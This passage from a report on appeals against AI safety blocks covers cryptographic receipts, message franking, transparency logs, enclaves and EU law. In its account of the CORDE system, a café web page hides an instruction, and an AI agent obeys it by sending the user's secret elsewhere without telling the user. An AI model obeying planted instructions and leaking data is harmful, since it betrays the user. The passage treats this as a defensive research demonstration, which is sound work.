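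Line 4 would be more useful to a firm with a stolen key. OpenAI already asks customers who appeal a warning or closure for the dates of any suspected unauthorised access, and a firm can answer the question much more easily if the notice gives the time of the request.

The notice leaves out the score and the threshold because the firm can answer every line without them. The notice also gives the provider no way to tell whether the passage a firm submits for line 5 is the text the classifier read or a cleaned-up copy. Nor can the provider tell whether a dishonest firm has replaced code C-4 with a milder one.

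## Records that prove what was sent without revealing it

The firm could solve this problem if its software had made a small cryptographic record when it sent the prompt. The record would reveal nothing about the text, but the firm could use it later to prove what the text was. Facebook built such records into its encrypted messaging in 2016 so that people could report abuse, and an AI service could adapt them for appeals.

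### Commitments

A *commitment* is a short value that fixes a message without revealing it. The customer's software makes one by picking a long random key and feeding the key and the message into a *hash function*, which turns an input of any length into a fixed number of bits (a *hash*). The customer hands over the hash and keeps the message and the key. The customer can later open the commitment by revealing both, and anyone can then repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches the hash.

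*Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) gives the two properties a commitment needs. It must be *hiding*, meaning that nobody can tell it apart from random bits, and *binding*, meaning that nobody can find two different messages, each with a key, that open the same commitment. The standard function HMAC-SHA-256 suits the purpose. Its output is 256 bits long, so the best general attack on binding takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts a second.

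The random key prevents the provider from using the record to check guesses about the prompt. Suppose the provider could guess everything in the tester's prompt except the last two numbers in the X-ray server's IP address. Each number has 256 possible values, which leaves 65,536 candidates. If the record were a plain hash of the prompt, a laptop could hash every candidate in about a second and find the one that matched. With a 256-bit random key in the calculation, the provider would have to guess the key too.

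Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes a format for logging AI refusals that requires only a plain hash of the prompt. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. Kamimura acknowledges the guessing attack and suggests access controls, limits on the number of queries and short retention. None of these stops whoever runs the log from guessing prompts, so a random key would protect customers better.

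### Message franking

In end-to-end encrypted messaging, only the sender and the recipients have the keys to read a message. If Bob reports a threat from Alice, the company that runs the app can't tell whether Alice sent it or Bob invented it. *Message franking* solves this. Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021), in *Outside Looking In*, describe its two guarantees: Bob can prove that he received a message from Alice, and he can't claim to have received one that she never sent. In outline, it works like this:

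1. Alice's app commits to the message with a fresh random key. It encrypts the message and the key for Bob and sends them with the commitment.
2. The company can't read the message. It uses a secret key of its own to compute a tag on the commitment, then passes everything on.
3. Bob's app decrypts the message and checks that it opens the commitment. If it doesn't, the app discards the message.
4. If Bob reports the message, his app sends the company the message, its key, the commitment and the tag. The company checks the tag and opens the commitment.

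Facebook introduced message franking, and Grubbs and colleagues gave it formal definitions in 2017. Under *receiver binding*, Bob can't report a message that Alice didn't send. Under *sender binding*, Alice can't send a message that Bob can read but not report. A year later, Dodis and colleagues showed that Facebook's design did not provide sender binding. *SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation in encrypted systems, notes that their attack made reports of abusive attachments fail. Other researchers have since extended franking to reports of part of a message and to services that hide who is talking to whom.

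Franking takes away some *deniability*. Kamara and colleagues explain that in an app such as Signal, Bob can be sure a message came from Alice but can't prove it to anyone else. With franking, he can prove it to the company.

### Other ways to moderate encrypted messages

Kamara and colleagues compared franking and other kinds of user reporting with four other approaches. They concluded that user reporting and metadata analysis, such as counting how many messages an account sends, are most likely to preserve the privacy that encryption is meant to provide. By 2021, WhatsApp said it was banning more than 300,000 accounts a month for suspected sharing of child abuse material, using information such as unencrypted profile pictures.

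The other approaches disclose more. Tracing lets the company find everyone who forwarded a reported message, so a report by the thousandth recipient could expose the 999 people before them. Programs that compare images with a list of known illegal ones can run on the company's server or the user's phone. If the company learns of a match, it learns something about a message it was not supposed to read, and the match may be false.

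Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in a different survey also shortened to *SoK*, classify such systems by who learns the result of a check. A system has *full client privacy* if the company learns nothing new, and only partial privacy if it learns that something matched. Meta's Incognito Chat is close to full client privacy because the classifier's verdict stays in the enclave, while OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is closer to partial privacy.

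Scheffler and Mayer examined 119 works in detail and found that the technical literature pays very little attention to notice and appeal. Some systems that report a match to the company cannot ensure that the user hears about it. They also note that if a reviewer decides a blocked message was harmless, the sender still needs a way to get it past the filter, and that a simple list of permitted messages creates its own privacy problems.

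### A receipt for a blocked prompt

Bob reports a message that Alice sent, but the security firm would show the reviewer its own message. Earlier franking schemes did not let senders report their own messages, because a sender could commit to one text and send another. Namavari and Ristenpart solve this by having the recipient's app confirm to the company that the message it received was valid. In an AI service, the recipient is the software in the enclave, which can make the same check.

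The following protocol is an illustration, not a description of any existing service.

1. The firm's software commits to the prompt with a random key. It encrypts the prompt and the key for the enclave and sends the commitment with them.
2. The enclave decrypts the prompt and the key and checks that they open the commitment. If they don't, it rejects the request.
3. The classifier assesses the prompt inside the enclave, which releases only the safety signal, "cyber abuse, high severity".
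4. The provider signs a receipt containing the commitment, the verdict, the classifier's version and the time. It sends the receipt to the firm and can keep a copy.
5. If the firm appeals, it gives the reviewer the prompt, the key and the receipt. The reviewer checks the signature, recomputes the commitment and compares it with the one on the receipt.

If the firm changes a single character of the prompt, the comparison fails. Without the check in step 2, the firm could commit to a harmless question, send a request for attack code and show the reviewer the harmless question.

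The protocol can also work under ZDR without an enclave. The provider's servers briefly handle the text in readable form, so they can run the check, sign the receipt and delete the prompt. On a service such as Incognito Chat, where the provider never learns the verdict, the enclave would sign the receipt with its own key and give it only to the user.

The commitment has to cover everything the classifier read, including any web page that the user's software never received. The enclave would have to commit to such material itself and send it to the user with the key. Facebook's trouble with attachments shows that a scheme that works for typed messages can fail for other content.

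A provider also has to choose between a tag and a signature. Only someone with the provider's secret key can check a tag, so an outside reviewer would need the provider's help. Anyone can check a signature, which makes it better for appeals. But a signature also makes leaks more damaging, because if a thief copies the firm's prompts, keys and receipts, the firm can no longer plausibly say the prompts are fake.

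The receipt could help with the problem Scheffler and Mayer describe of getting a cleared message past the filter. After a successful appeal, the provider could sign a pass for the commitment in the receipt, and the enclave would let exactly that text through. The provider would not need to keep a list of permitted prompts. The pass would not cover a reworded prompt, so a tester whose daily work resembles misuse would still need a broader exemption.

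A valid receipt proves that the firm's account sent this prompt and that version 8.3 of the classifier labelled it cyber abuse, but not that the label was correct. If the prompt includes the sentence "The hospital has authorised this test", the receipt proves only that the sentence was in the prompt. The reviewer still has to check whether it is true against the contract and the list of systems the firm may attack. Kamimura's draft has the same limit, because a logged refusal shows that the provider claimed to refuse a request, and when, but not that the refusal was correct.

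### Proving one message out of eight

The tester's conversation probably contained more than one message, and the firm may want to show only some of them. A *hash tree* lets the firm do this with a single signature for the whole conversation.

Suppose the conversation has eight messages with commitments c₁ to c₈. The software hashes the commitments in pairs. Hashing c₁ and c₂ together gives h₁₂, and the other pairs give h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The software then hashes these four values in pairs to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and hashes those two together to get the *root*. The provider signs the root.

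To prove what message 3 said, the firm reveals the message and its key, along with three hashes: c₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The reviewer then works upwards:

| The reviewer computes | From |
|---|---|
| c₃ | the message and its key |
| h₃₄ | c₃ and c₄ |
| h₁₂₃₄ | h₁₂ and h₃₄ |
| the root | h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈ |

If the result equals the signed root, message 3 was the third message in the conversation. The reviewer has learned nothing about the other seven messages. Doubling the number of messages adds one hash to the proof, so a conversation of about a thousand messages needs ten hashes.

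Selective disclosure can also mislead. The firm could show the request for attack code and leave out the next message, which asked how to hide the attack from the hospital. Namavari and Ristenpart give a similar example from messaging, in which Alice makes Bob seem to mock her loss by leaving out the message he was answering.

A signed message count exposes such omissions. If the provider signs "eight messages" with the root and the firm shows messages 1, 3 and 5, the reviewer knows five are missing and where they belong. The firm can tell the reviewer that message 2 names a client and offer to reveal it to someone the client trusts. Whether an unexplained gap should count against the firm is a question about the burden of proof.

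In Namavari and Ristenpart's scheme for two people, the company keeps only four numbers for each conversation: how many messages each person has sent and received. Each time a message is sent or received, the company puts the current numbers in a tagged record of that event. The researchers found that an earlier scheme, which relied on the users' apps to report the order of messages, let a malicious user make the other person's report show the wrong order. An AI provider should therefore count the messages itself.

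The provider also needs to remember the latest count. Otherwise, the firm could present the genuine receipt signed after message 5 and say that the conversation ended there. Namavari and Ristenpart offer a version in which users store the counters, but it relies on an honest user to report anyone who reuses an old counter, and in an appeal the only user is the firm, which has a reason to cheat.

Counting messages within one conversation leaves another gap, because the firm could have used a separate conversation to ask about hiding the attack. The provider could instead count all the messages an account sends. This would reduce privacy little on services that already count requests for billing.

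### Transparency logs and split views

Receipts stop a customer from changing the prompt, but a provider that learns its classifier version was faulty could still sign a second receipt for the same prompt with a different version. A *transparency log* makes this harder. It is an append-only record, usually built as a hash tree, and anyone who has saved an earlier root can check that the current log still contains all the earlier entries. If the provider must log each receipt when issuing it, an altered receipt added a week later will appear among that week's entries, which shows that it was added late.

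The firm can check only the log it sees. A dishonest provider could keep two logs and show one to the firm and the other to an auditor, and each would pass every check on its own. Readers can detect this *split view* by comparing the roots they have received, or independent witnesses can compare them on the readers' behalf. The provider can also enter its records in several logs run by different organisations. In a related attack, *rollback*, the provider shows an old version of the log that predates an embarrassing entry.

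Kamimura's draft adds a check on whether the entries are complete. The AI system must log each request before any safety check begins, then log exactly one outcome: a refusal, an answer or an error. An auditor can compare the totals:

requests = refusals + answers + errors.

A request without an outcome suggests incomplete logging, unless the system is still processing the request. If the provider deletes both a request and its outcome, the totals of requests and outcomes still match, and only the append-only log can reveal the deletion. If the provider never logged the request, neither check can detect the omission, but the customer might notice that its software sent a request and received no receipt.

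Nobody outside Kamimura's organisation is known to have implemented the format. According to the October 2026 draft, no regulator, court or auditor has yet accepted a package of such records as evidence.

### CORDE: a record of everything that leaves the enclave

A useful enclave has to let some data out, so that an AI agent can search the web and the provider can get the safety signals it wants. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a system that lets data derived from a user's conversation leave the enclave only after the software has recorded its exact contents, the recipient and the reason. The user can read these records at any time.

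CORDE uses two enclaves. One runs the AI model and the agent, and the other keeps the log. When the agent wants to search the web, the first enclave sends the query to the second, waits for confirmation that the log contains it, and only then sends it out.

A provider could still try a split view by running two log enclaves, both with the correct software. CORDE prevents this by tying each copy of the AI service to one log, identified by a public key. The user's software checks the key before sending any data and later checks that the records it retrieves come from the same log. The log numbers each user's records consecutively, starting at 1. When the user requests the records, the log signs the latest number together with a fresh random value from the user, so the provider can't replay an old answer. If the latest number is 40, the user's software checks that it has received all 40 records.

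Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with made-up data. A user told an agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeyed without telling the user. The user found the secret in the log and sent the provider a summary with the secret blacked out. The provider then started a second AI agent inside the enclave to investigate. This agent read the saved conversation, identified the web page as the source of the instruction and wrote a report that left out the secret. CORDE logged the report before releasing it to the provider.

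This could help in an appeal. If OpenAI's safety signals went through such a log, the security firm would have a copy of exactly what OpenAI's staff had received. The conversation would still exist in encrypted form even if the firm had kept no copy. An investigator in the enclave could compare the tester's target with the hospital's list and release only the result. But the demonstration involved one simple incident, and finding the source of a leak is easier than judging whether an attack was authorised. A language model that reads the conversation can also make mistakes or follow instructions that a dishonest customer planted in it.

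Logging increased the average task time by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a set of tests in which agents use simulated apps. The agent made about 19 external calls per task, and each record took about 43 milliseconds. All 13,402 calls that reached the server had a matching record.

The percentage is low partly because the model was slow. If the model took a tenth of the time, the same 0.8 seconds of logging would add about 5%. The agent also completed only 13% of the tasks, with or without logging, so these results are better evidence about delay than about how the system would work with a capable agent.

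CORDE requires users to trust the chips, and to trust the software after reviewing it themselves or relying on an auditor. The researchers' automatic checker covers much of the agent's code but not the program that runs the model. They also assume that the provider won't cheat in ways that leave visible traces, such as recording data in a code that only it can read. If the log enclaves crash badly enough, the records may become unreadable, but the user will get an error rather than a list that wrongly appears complete. CORDE also doesn't limit how much the provider can learn from many small disclosures.

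### Checking text that stays encrypted

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A provider could in principle use it to run a safety check without ever having the readable text, even inside an enclave. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) tests this on actions that AI agents propose, such as sending an email.

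In the SealCall system, trusted software on the user's side turns the user's instructions, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts the list. An outside auditor measures how similar the encrypted list is to encrypted examples of unsafe actions. The user's software decrypts the similarity scores and blocks the action if the highest one exceeds a threshold.

The researchers tested SealCall on 1,252 proposed actions, of which 535 were unsafe. At its best setting, it had an F1 score of 0.840. F1 combines the share of unsafe actions that a system flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. SealCall wrongly flagged 11.2% of the safe actions. A provider couldn't suspend accounts based on these flags, since even for the hypothetical classifier that wrongly flagged only 0.1%, only about half of the flags were correct.

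Encryption did not cause these errors, since the encrypted and unencrypted calculations led to the same decision in all 760 comparisons. In a typical set-up, the encrypted calculation took 0.176 seconds, against about 19 millionths of a second without encryption. Preparing the text added about half a second. A simpler statistical method reached an F1 score of 0.913, and its encrypted calculation took 0.043 seconds.

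SealCall had the most trouble judging whether an action was authorised, which is what matters in the hospital case. Luo and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios in which the same action was safe under one set of permissions and unsafe under another, with two wordings of each. SealCall did not get all four versions right in any scenario, so it can't reliably tell an authorised attack from an unauthorised one.

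In this design, the user's software makes the final decision. That works when users want protection from their own agents, but a provider that suspects the user of misuse can't leave the decision to that software. Luo and colleagues also assume that the auditor follows the protocol, because a dishonest one could return a false score.

### Proving which classifier gave the verdict

The provider's signature on a receipt shows that the provider stands by the verdict, but not that version 8.3 of the classifier produced it. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. The provider would publish a commitment to the classifier's *weights*, the numbers set during training. The proof would then establish that the committed classifier, applied to the committed prompt, gives "cyber abuse, high severity". An outsider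 could check the proof without seeing the prompt or the classifier.

Allen and colleagues describe several systems that produce such proofs for language models, but consider them early-stage. Creating a proof takes orders of magnitude longer than running the model, and long texts are particularly difficult. Most systems also round the model's numbers to make the proof manageable, so the rounded model can give a different answer from the model the provider runs.

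Appeals may be a relatively good use for slow proofs. A misuse classifier can be much smaller than the model it protects, and the provider would need a proof only for the few contested verdicts. But whoever creates the proof needs both the firm's prompt and the provider's classifier weights, so an enclave may have to create the proof anyway.

| Way to show which classifier ran | Extra work | Main weakness |
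|---|---|---|
| The enclave signs the verdict | Little | Fails if someone breaks into the enclave |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Orders of magnitude more than running the classifier | Too slow for every request; rounding can change the verdict |
| Statistical spot check of the model's internal steps | Milliseconds | Can catch a substituted model, but a provider that invents the steps may get away with it |
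| Running the classifier again after an appeal | None until someone appeals | Needs the prompt and the old version |

For now, the enclave's signature is the most practical choice for routine receipts, and a second run is the simplest check when a customer appeals.

### When the records fail

**Lost keys.** If the firm loses the random key, neither it nor the provider can open the commitment. The firm's software could derive every key from a single master key, so the firm would have to back up only one. But anyone who stole the master key and had the receipts could then test guesses about every prompt. The firm also needs the prompt itself to open the commitment, so receipts don't help a small firm whose software saved no text.

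Providers replace classifiers often, and a reviewer can rerun the version that blocked a prompt only if the provider has kept it. The provider should archive each version at least until the deadline for appeals has passed, and publish a hash of it on release so that reviewers can detect a later substitution. Version numbers are easy to overlook. For example, *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) proposes signed reports of simulated attacks that an agent-control system refused, but the reports don't yet show which build of the software the operator tested.

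Even the right version of the classifier may not give the same score twice. Allen and colleagues explain that computers round after each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The order can vary between chips and sometimes between runs on the same chip. If the threshold is 0.9, a prompt might score 0.9001 on one run and 0.8999 on another. The provider can fix the order of the calculations, which may slow them down, or agree in advance how large a difference a reviewer should ignore. If a suspension depends on the fourth decimal place, the reviewer should treat the score as inconclusive and look at the other evidence.

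**Attacks on enclaves.** A receipt is only as reliable as the enclave that checks the commitment. An attacker who can read the enclave's memory may learn the prompt. One of the flaws that auditors found in Meta's system could have allowed this. An attacker who steals the enclave's signing key can forge receipts for verdicts that no classifier produced.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an enclave design and, following common practice, excludes dangers such as side channels, physical attacks on the machine and components tampered with before delivery. Shiina and colleagues also exclude side channels, and assume that the operator can't return the log enclave to an earlier state. Physical attacks matter because the provider or its cloud company usually keeps the machine in its own building.

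An attacker may be able to recover text from the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing it. Huang and colleagues split this work between an enclave and ordinary chips outside it, then tested how much text could be recovered from the outside chips. When the intermediate numbers left the enclave unprotected, known attacks could recover more than 97.5% of the *tokens*, the pieces of words that a model processes. Disguising the intermediate numbers by adding random ones cut this to an average of 1.34%.

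Customers can protect themselves against some forgeries by signing each commitment with their own key. Nobody could then attribute a prompt to a customer without that customer's signing key, even after breaking into the enclave. The signature would also help in a dispute over a stolen API key, unless the thief had taken the signing key too.

A log's metadata can identify people even if the log contains no prompts. Kamimura warns that timestamps reveal patterns of activity and that session numbers link requests to one another. An outsider who saw an entry showing 40 blocked cybersecurity requests on a Sunday night, from a firm known to work for one hospital, would learn a good deal about when and where to attack. Replacing the firm's name with a pseudonym helps only until someone connects one entry to the firm, because the same pseudonym then identifies the firm's other entries.

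A provider can avoid most of this by publishing only the root of the log and showing each customer its own entries. CORDE already restricts its records in a similar way. Outsiders could still check that nobody had rewritten the log, but they couldn't count blocks or reversals from it, so the provider would have to publish those totals separately.

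## What European law requires

No European law requires a provider to issue such receipts, but two EU laws require some companies to explain a restriction, consider a complaint or involve a human in the decision. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to companies that carry or store information for their users. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people when a computer makes an important decision about them. The EU adopted both laws before ChatGPT came out, so it is often unclear how they apply to a chatbot. A service that keeps no prompts may fall outside the DSA altogether.

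### The duties in the Digital Services Act

The DSA governs *intermediary services*, which handle information from their users. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reproduces the definitions. A mere conduit transmits the information, a caching service stores it briefly to speed up transmission to others, and a *hosting service* stores it at the user's request. An *online platform* is a hosting service that also makes the information available to the public, as Facebook does.

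The duties accumulate from one kind of service to the next. The table follows the final text of the Act, as published by the Council of the EU.

| Article | Services it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services | Explain in the terms of service how the company restricts users, including by automated means, and enforce those terms objectively and proportionately |
| 17 | Hosting services | Give the user a statement of reasons no later than the day the restriction starts |
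| 20 | Online platforms, except small ones | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not decide them solely by automated means |
| 21 | Online platforms, except small ones | Engage in good faith with an independent settlement body that the user chooses |
| 23 | Online platforms, except small ones | Suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, after a warning and a case-by-case assessment |

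A statement of reasons must give the rule, the facts and any use of automation, all of which the EU's public database also records. It must also explain why the content breaks the rule and tell the user how to challenge the outcome. The company must be as precise as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances". A provider that receives only "cyber abuse, high severity" could argue that it has nothing more precise to give, but that is a weak excuse if software on the customer's side could have written a fuller reason.

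Article 20 requires more than most AI companies offer on their appeal pages. If a complaint shows that the content broke no rule, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay, and qualified staff must supervise the process. A user who still disagrees can go to a settlement body under Article 21, free or for a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. But the body has up to 90 days to decide, or 180 in a very complex case, and its decision binds neither side, so it would be of little help to a security firm whose hospital test ends on Friday.

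Article 23 applies only to manifestly illegal content, but its list of factors would suit safety blocks too. The platform has to consider how many items were illegal, what share they made up of everything the user provided, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. By that standard, three flags in 5,000 requests should count less against a user than three in ten.

The Act also requires all but small intermediaries to publish yearly reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. In its report for 2024, OpenAI cited a 42% improvement in an internal test of its moderation model. Outsiders can't work out from this figure how many accounts the company wrongly closed.

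### Does the user "provide" a prompt?

Hosting means storing information that the user provides. Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that this doesn't describe a large AI model, because users ask for information and the model writes the text. They also relied on the EU Court of Justice's eBay ruling, which held that a company can lose its legal status as a host if it stops being neutral towards its users' content. Lorente and Gardhouse agree in *Between search and platform* (2026) that the model's answers aren't hosted content, but they point out that the prompt unquestionably comes from the user.

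Lorente and Gardhouse have the better argument. The recruiter who pasted candidates' CVs into ChatGPT provided information in any ordinary sense. The eBay ruling concerned a host's protection from liability for what its users do, which is separate from whether the host owes those users an explanation.

The distinction between prompts and answers still matters for some blocks. Article 17 covers restrictions that a company imposes because the information *provided by the user* is illegal or breaks its terms. If a classifier stops an answer because of what the model was writing, the provider can argue that the user didn't provide the offending text. That argument is harder to make if the provider suspended an account because of a prompt.

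### Can a service be a host if it stores nothing?

Storage is a harder problem. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT stores prompts at the user's request, even though users don't explicitly ask for this. People go back to old conversations and continue them, which is only possible if the service keeps the text. This reading of the law is reasonable for an ordinary ChatGPT account with history switched on.

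The same argument works against a ZDR customer, who has asked the provider not to store anything. The service isn't obviously a mere conduit either, because the model writes something new instead of passing the prompt along, and it isn't a cache that speeds up delivery to other users. If it fits none of the definitions, it isn't an intermediary service, so the DSA doesn't apply and the customer loses even the basic protection of Article 14.

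A court could try to avoid this result by treating the few moments of processing as storage, but even Lorente and Gardhouse, who want a broad reading, say that hosting requires longer storage that is a key part of the service.

Services that keep some text are harder to classify. Anthropic's 30-day logs serve its own monitoring, so it would be odd to call that storage "at the request of" the customer. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the cloud company that stores the customer's records looks more like the host than OpenAI does. But an API feature that saves a customer's files or conversations for later probably is hosting. The DSA allows for mixed services and applies each set of rules only to the part of the service that fits it.

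The law therefore gives the weakest rights to customers who can't count on a reviewer to open a log, and who most need a good explanation for that reason. The lawmakers probably didn't intend this. They were writing for services that store users' posts, and a company that held no content had little to moderate.

### Private chats and published GPTs

Articles 20, 21 and 23 bind only online platforms, and a service counts as one only if it makes information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. A private prompt doesn't meet that test. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, even a ChatGPT conversation shared by link doesn't meet it, because other users can't search for the conversation. But they think *custom GPTs* qualify. These are versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up with special instructions and can publish in a store.

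Someone whose published GPT disappears from the store therefore has a good claim to a complaint procedure under Article 20. The claim is less clear if OpenAI closes a whole account over a private chat and the user's published GPTs also disappear. The user could argue that a platform has terminated their account, while OpenAI could answer that it acted over the chat and that the platform rules cover only the store.

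OpenAI has read its duties more broadly than it could have. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video tool Sora. It says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 but does not list them. The report for 2024 was a little more specific, stating that users whose accounts OpenAI had terminated could generally appeal and that a human agent reviewed the appeal. Neither report lists the API, which a security firm with a ZDR account would be using.

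Some of OpenAI's other wording falls short of what the Act requires of hosts. OpenAI says in its general policy of May 2026 that it "may" notify users of an enforcement action and its reasons, but Article 17 requires hosts to do so. The policy also doesn't mention independent settlement bodies, although platforms must make information about them easy to find.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT's status under the DSA comes from its ability to search the web. When OpenAI first reported user numbers above the Act's threshold of 45 million a month, a European Commission spokesman quoted by GDN Online said large language models could fall under the Act, but only after a "case-by-case" analysis. The Commission finished that analysis on August 31, 2026, and announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large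 online search engine.

The designation brings extra duties from January 2027, when OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, including risks to fundamental rights. OpenAI reports in *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* that an average of about 185.6 million people a month in the EU used the search function over the six months to September 30.

This gives a blocked user no personal right of appeal. The duties in Articles 20 and 21 apply only to platforms, and the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms on the same day but not ChatGPT. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are a type of hosting service, which would require them to give reasons under Article 17, but they acknowledge that scholars have reached no consensus. The Act leaves the classification of such services to case-by-case assessment.

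The legal status of ordinary chatting is also unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and that its decision doesn't appear to separate the functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messages. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* raises a more basic doubt about whether writing an answer to a prompt is an intermediary's activity at all.

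The designation could still help wrongly blocked users indirectly. A filter that keeps refusing lawful questions about medicine or security restricts people's access to information, and OpenAI could reasonably treat that as a risk to fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that approved outside researchers will be able to request data to study such risks. A researcher could request data on how often the filter refuses harmless searches, which nobody outside the company can measure now.

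Among smaller providers, Anthropic has named a contact point for EU users and reported that its audience, up to October 2025, was well below the threshold, but it doesn't specify which kind of service it considers itself to be. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* gives an estimate of about 600,000 monthly EU users for the chat service Duck.ai, based on queries that involve a web search. Companies seem to accept that searching the web brings a chatbot under the Act, but an API customer who asks a model for code without a web search can't rely on that.

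### One refusal or a suspended account

Even if a provider is a host, Article 17 requires it to give users a statement of reasons only for certain restrictions: limits on the visibility of specific content, limits on payments, suspension or termination of the service "in whole or in part", and suspension or termination of the account.

The list plainly includes closing an account, but probably not a single refusal. If ChatGPT declines to write a novelist's scene about a garage laboratory, the novelist still has access to the service and to everything stored there. Treating the refusal as a very short, partial suspension would mean that every "I can't help with that" required a formal notice, and it is hard to believe that lawmakers wanted this.

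Several blocks fall in between. If OpenAI revokes a customer's access to one model for a week, that looks like a partial suspension of the service. If a provider sends all of someone's requests to a weaker model for a long period, that is arguably a partial suspension too. A warning restricts nothing, but OpenAI files warnings under suspension of the service in its DSA statistics, so it may read the category more broadly than it has to.

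### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR applies whether or not a company is a host. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

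Only human beings have these rights. If OpenAI suspends a security company, the company can't invoke Article 22, however much it loses. A self-employed tester can, and perhaps so can an employee whose personal identifier the provider has blocked. The employee may first have to work out whether to ask the employer or the AI company. For ordinary processing, the AI company usually acts on the employer's behalf, and the employer has to answer the request. But when the AI company decides for its own reasons to penalize someone, it probably isn't acting on anyone else's behalf.

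The effect must also be significant. One refused prompt won't be enough, but losing an account that a person depends on for income might be. The case is stronger if the provider has also recorded the person as a suspected criminal.

A provider can say that its suspensions aren't "solely" automated because a member of staff approves each one. On an operator-blind service, however, that person sees only a category and a severity, and so has almost no basis for disagreeing with the system.

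The Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay a loan, and a bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

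By analogy, a classifier's label of "cyber abuse, high severity" counts as the decision if staff almost always suspend accounts that receive it. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, which created the gap the Court wanted to close, whereas an AI provider both runs the classifier and suspends the account. But the Court treated the score as the decision even though the bank formally made it, so it is unlikely to give much weight to approval by an employee who has no way to question the label.

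If Article 22 applies, the person can demand a human reviewer. The article doesn't specify what the reviewer has to read, so a provider could appoint someone who has full authority to lift the suspension but cannot read the prompt.

### What the provider has to explain

Under Article 15, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If the company makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". It normally has a month to answer.

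In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

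That last suggestion would suit a safety block well. A self-employed tester could learn that the classifier would not have flagged the request if it had mentioned the hospital's permission. The classifier would have to run on both versions of the text, but it could do so inside an enclave at the time of the block, with the result sent only to the tester.

The agency also objected that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that wants to withhold information on this ground must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

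AI providers are more likely to object that an explanation would help attackers. This is a better objection than commercial secrecy because the harm would fall on third parties. The Court's procedure could still handle it, because a regulator could examine the classifier in confidence and check that the reason given to the user was true, without publishing the threshold.

### Data that no longer exists

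An access request covers only the data the company still has. The GDPR's preamble states that a company should not keep personal data just to answer possible requests, and the regulation's general rules favour early deletion. So a ZDR provider doesn't break the law by having no prompt to hand over.

Article 11 covers companies that hold data but can't tell whose it is. A company doesn't have to collect more information just to identify people. If it can show that it can't identify the person making a request, most of the access rights don't apply unless that person provides information that makes identification possible. For example, someone whose block is logged under a pseudonym could send the request ID from the error message, which would let the provider find the entry.

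Article 11 doesn't help the person recreate a deleted prompt. It also doesn't excuse a provider from answering an access request in an ordinary suspension, because the provider knows which account it suspended. The provider may also still hold the flags, as Anthropic does under ZDR, and a flag linked to an identifiable person is personal data. An access request is therefore an easy way for an individual to find out what label the provider recorded, when it did so, and whether earlier flags counted against them.

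Under Article 18, a person can also ask a company to keep data it no longer needs if the person needs it for a legal claim. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, a banned user could make this request before then to stop the only readable copy from being deleted during the appeal.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. The part on artificial intelligence has passed. The Council adopted it on June 29, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It amends the AI Act, and most of the attention went to a delay in the rules for high-risk systems. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with these systems, in areas such as credit and employment, but that right doesn't cover the suspension of an AI account for misuse.

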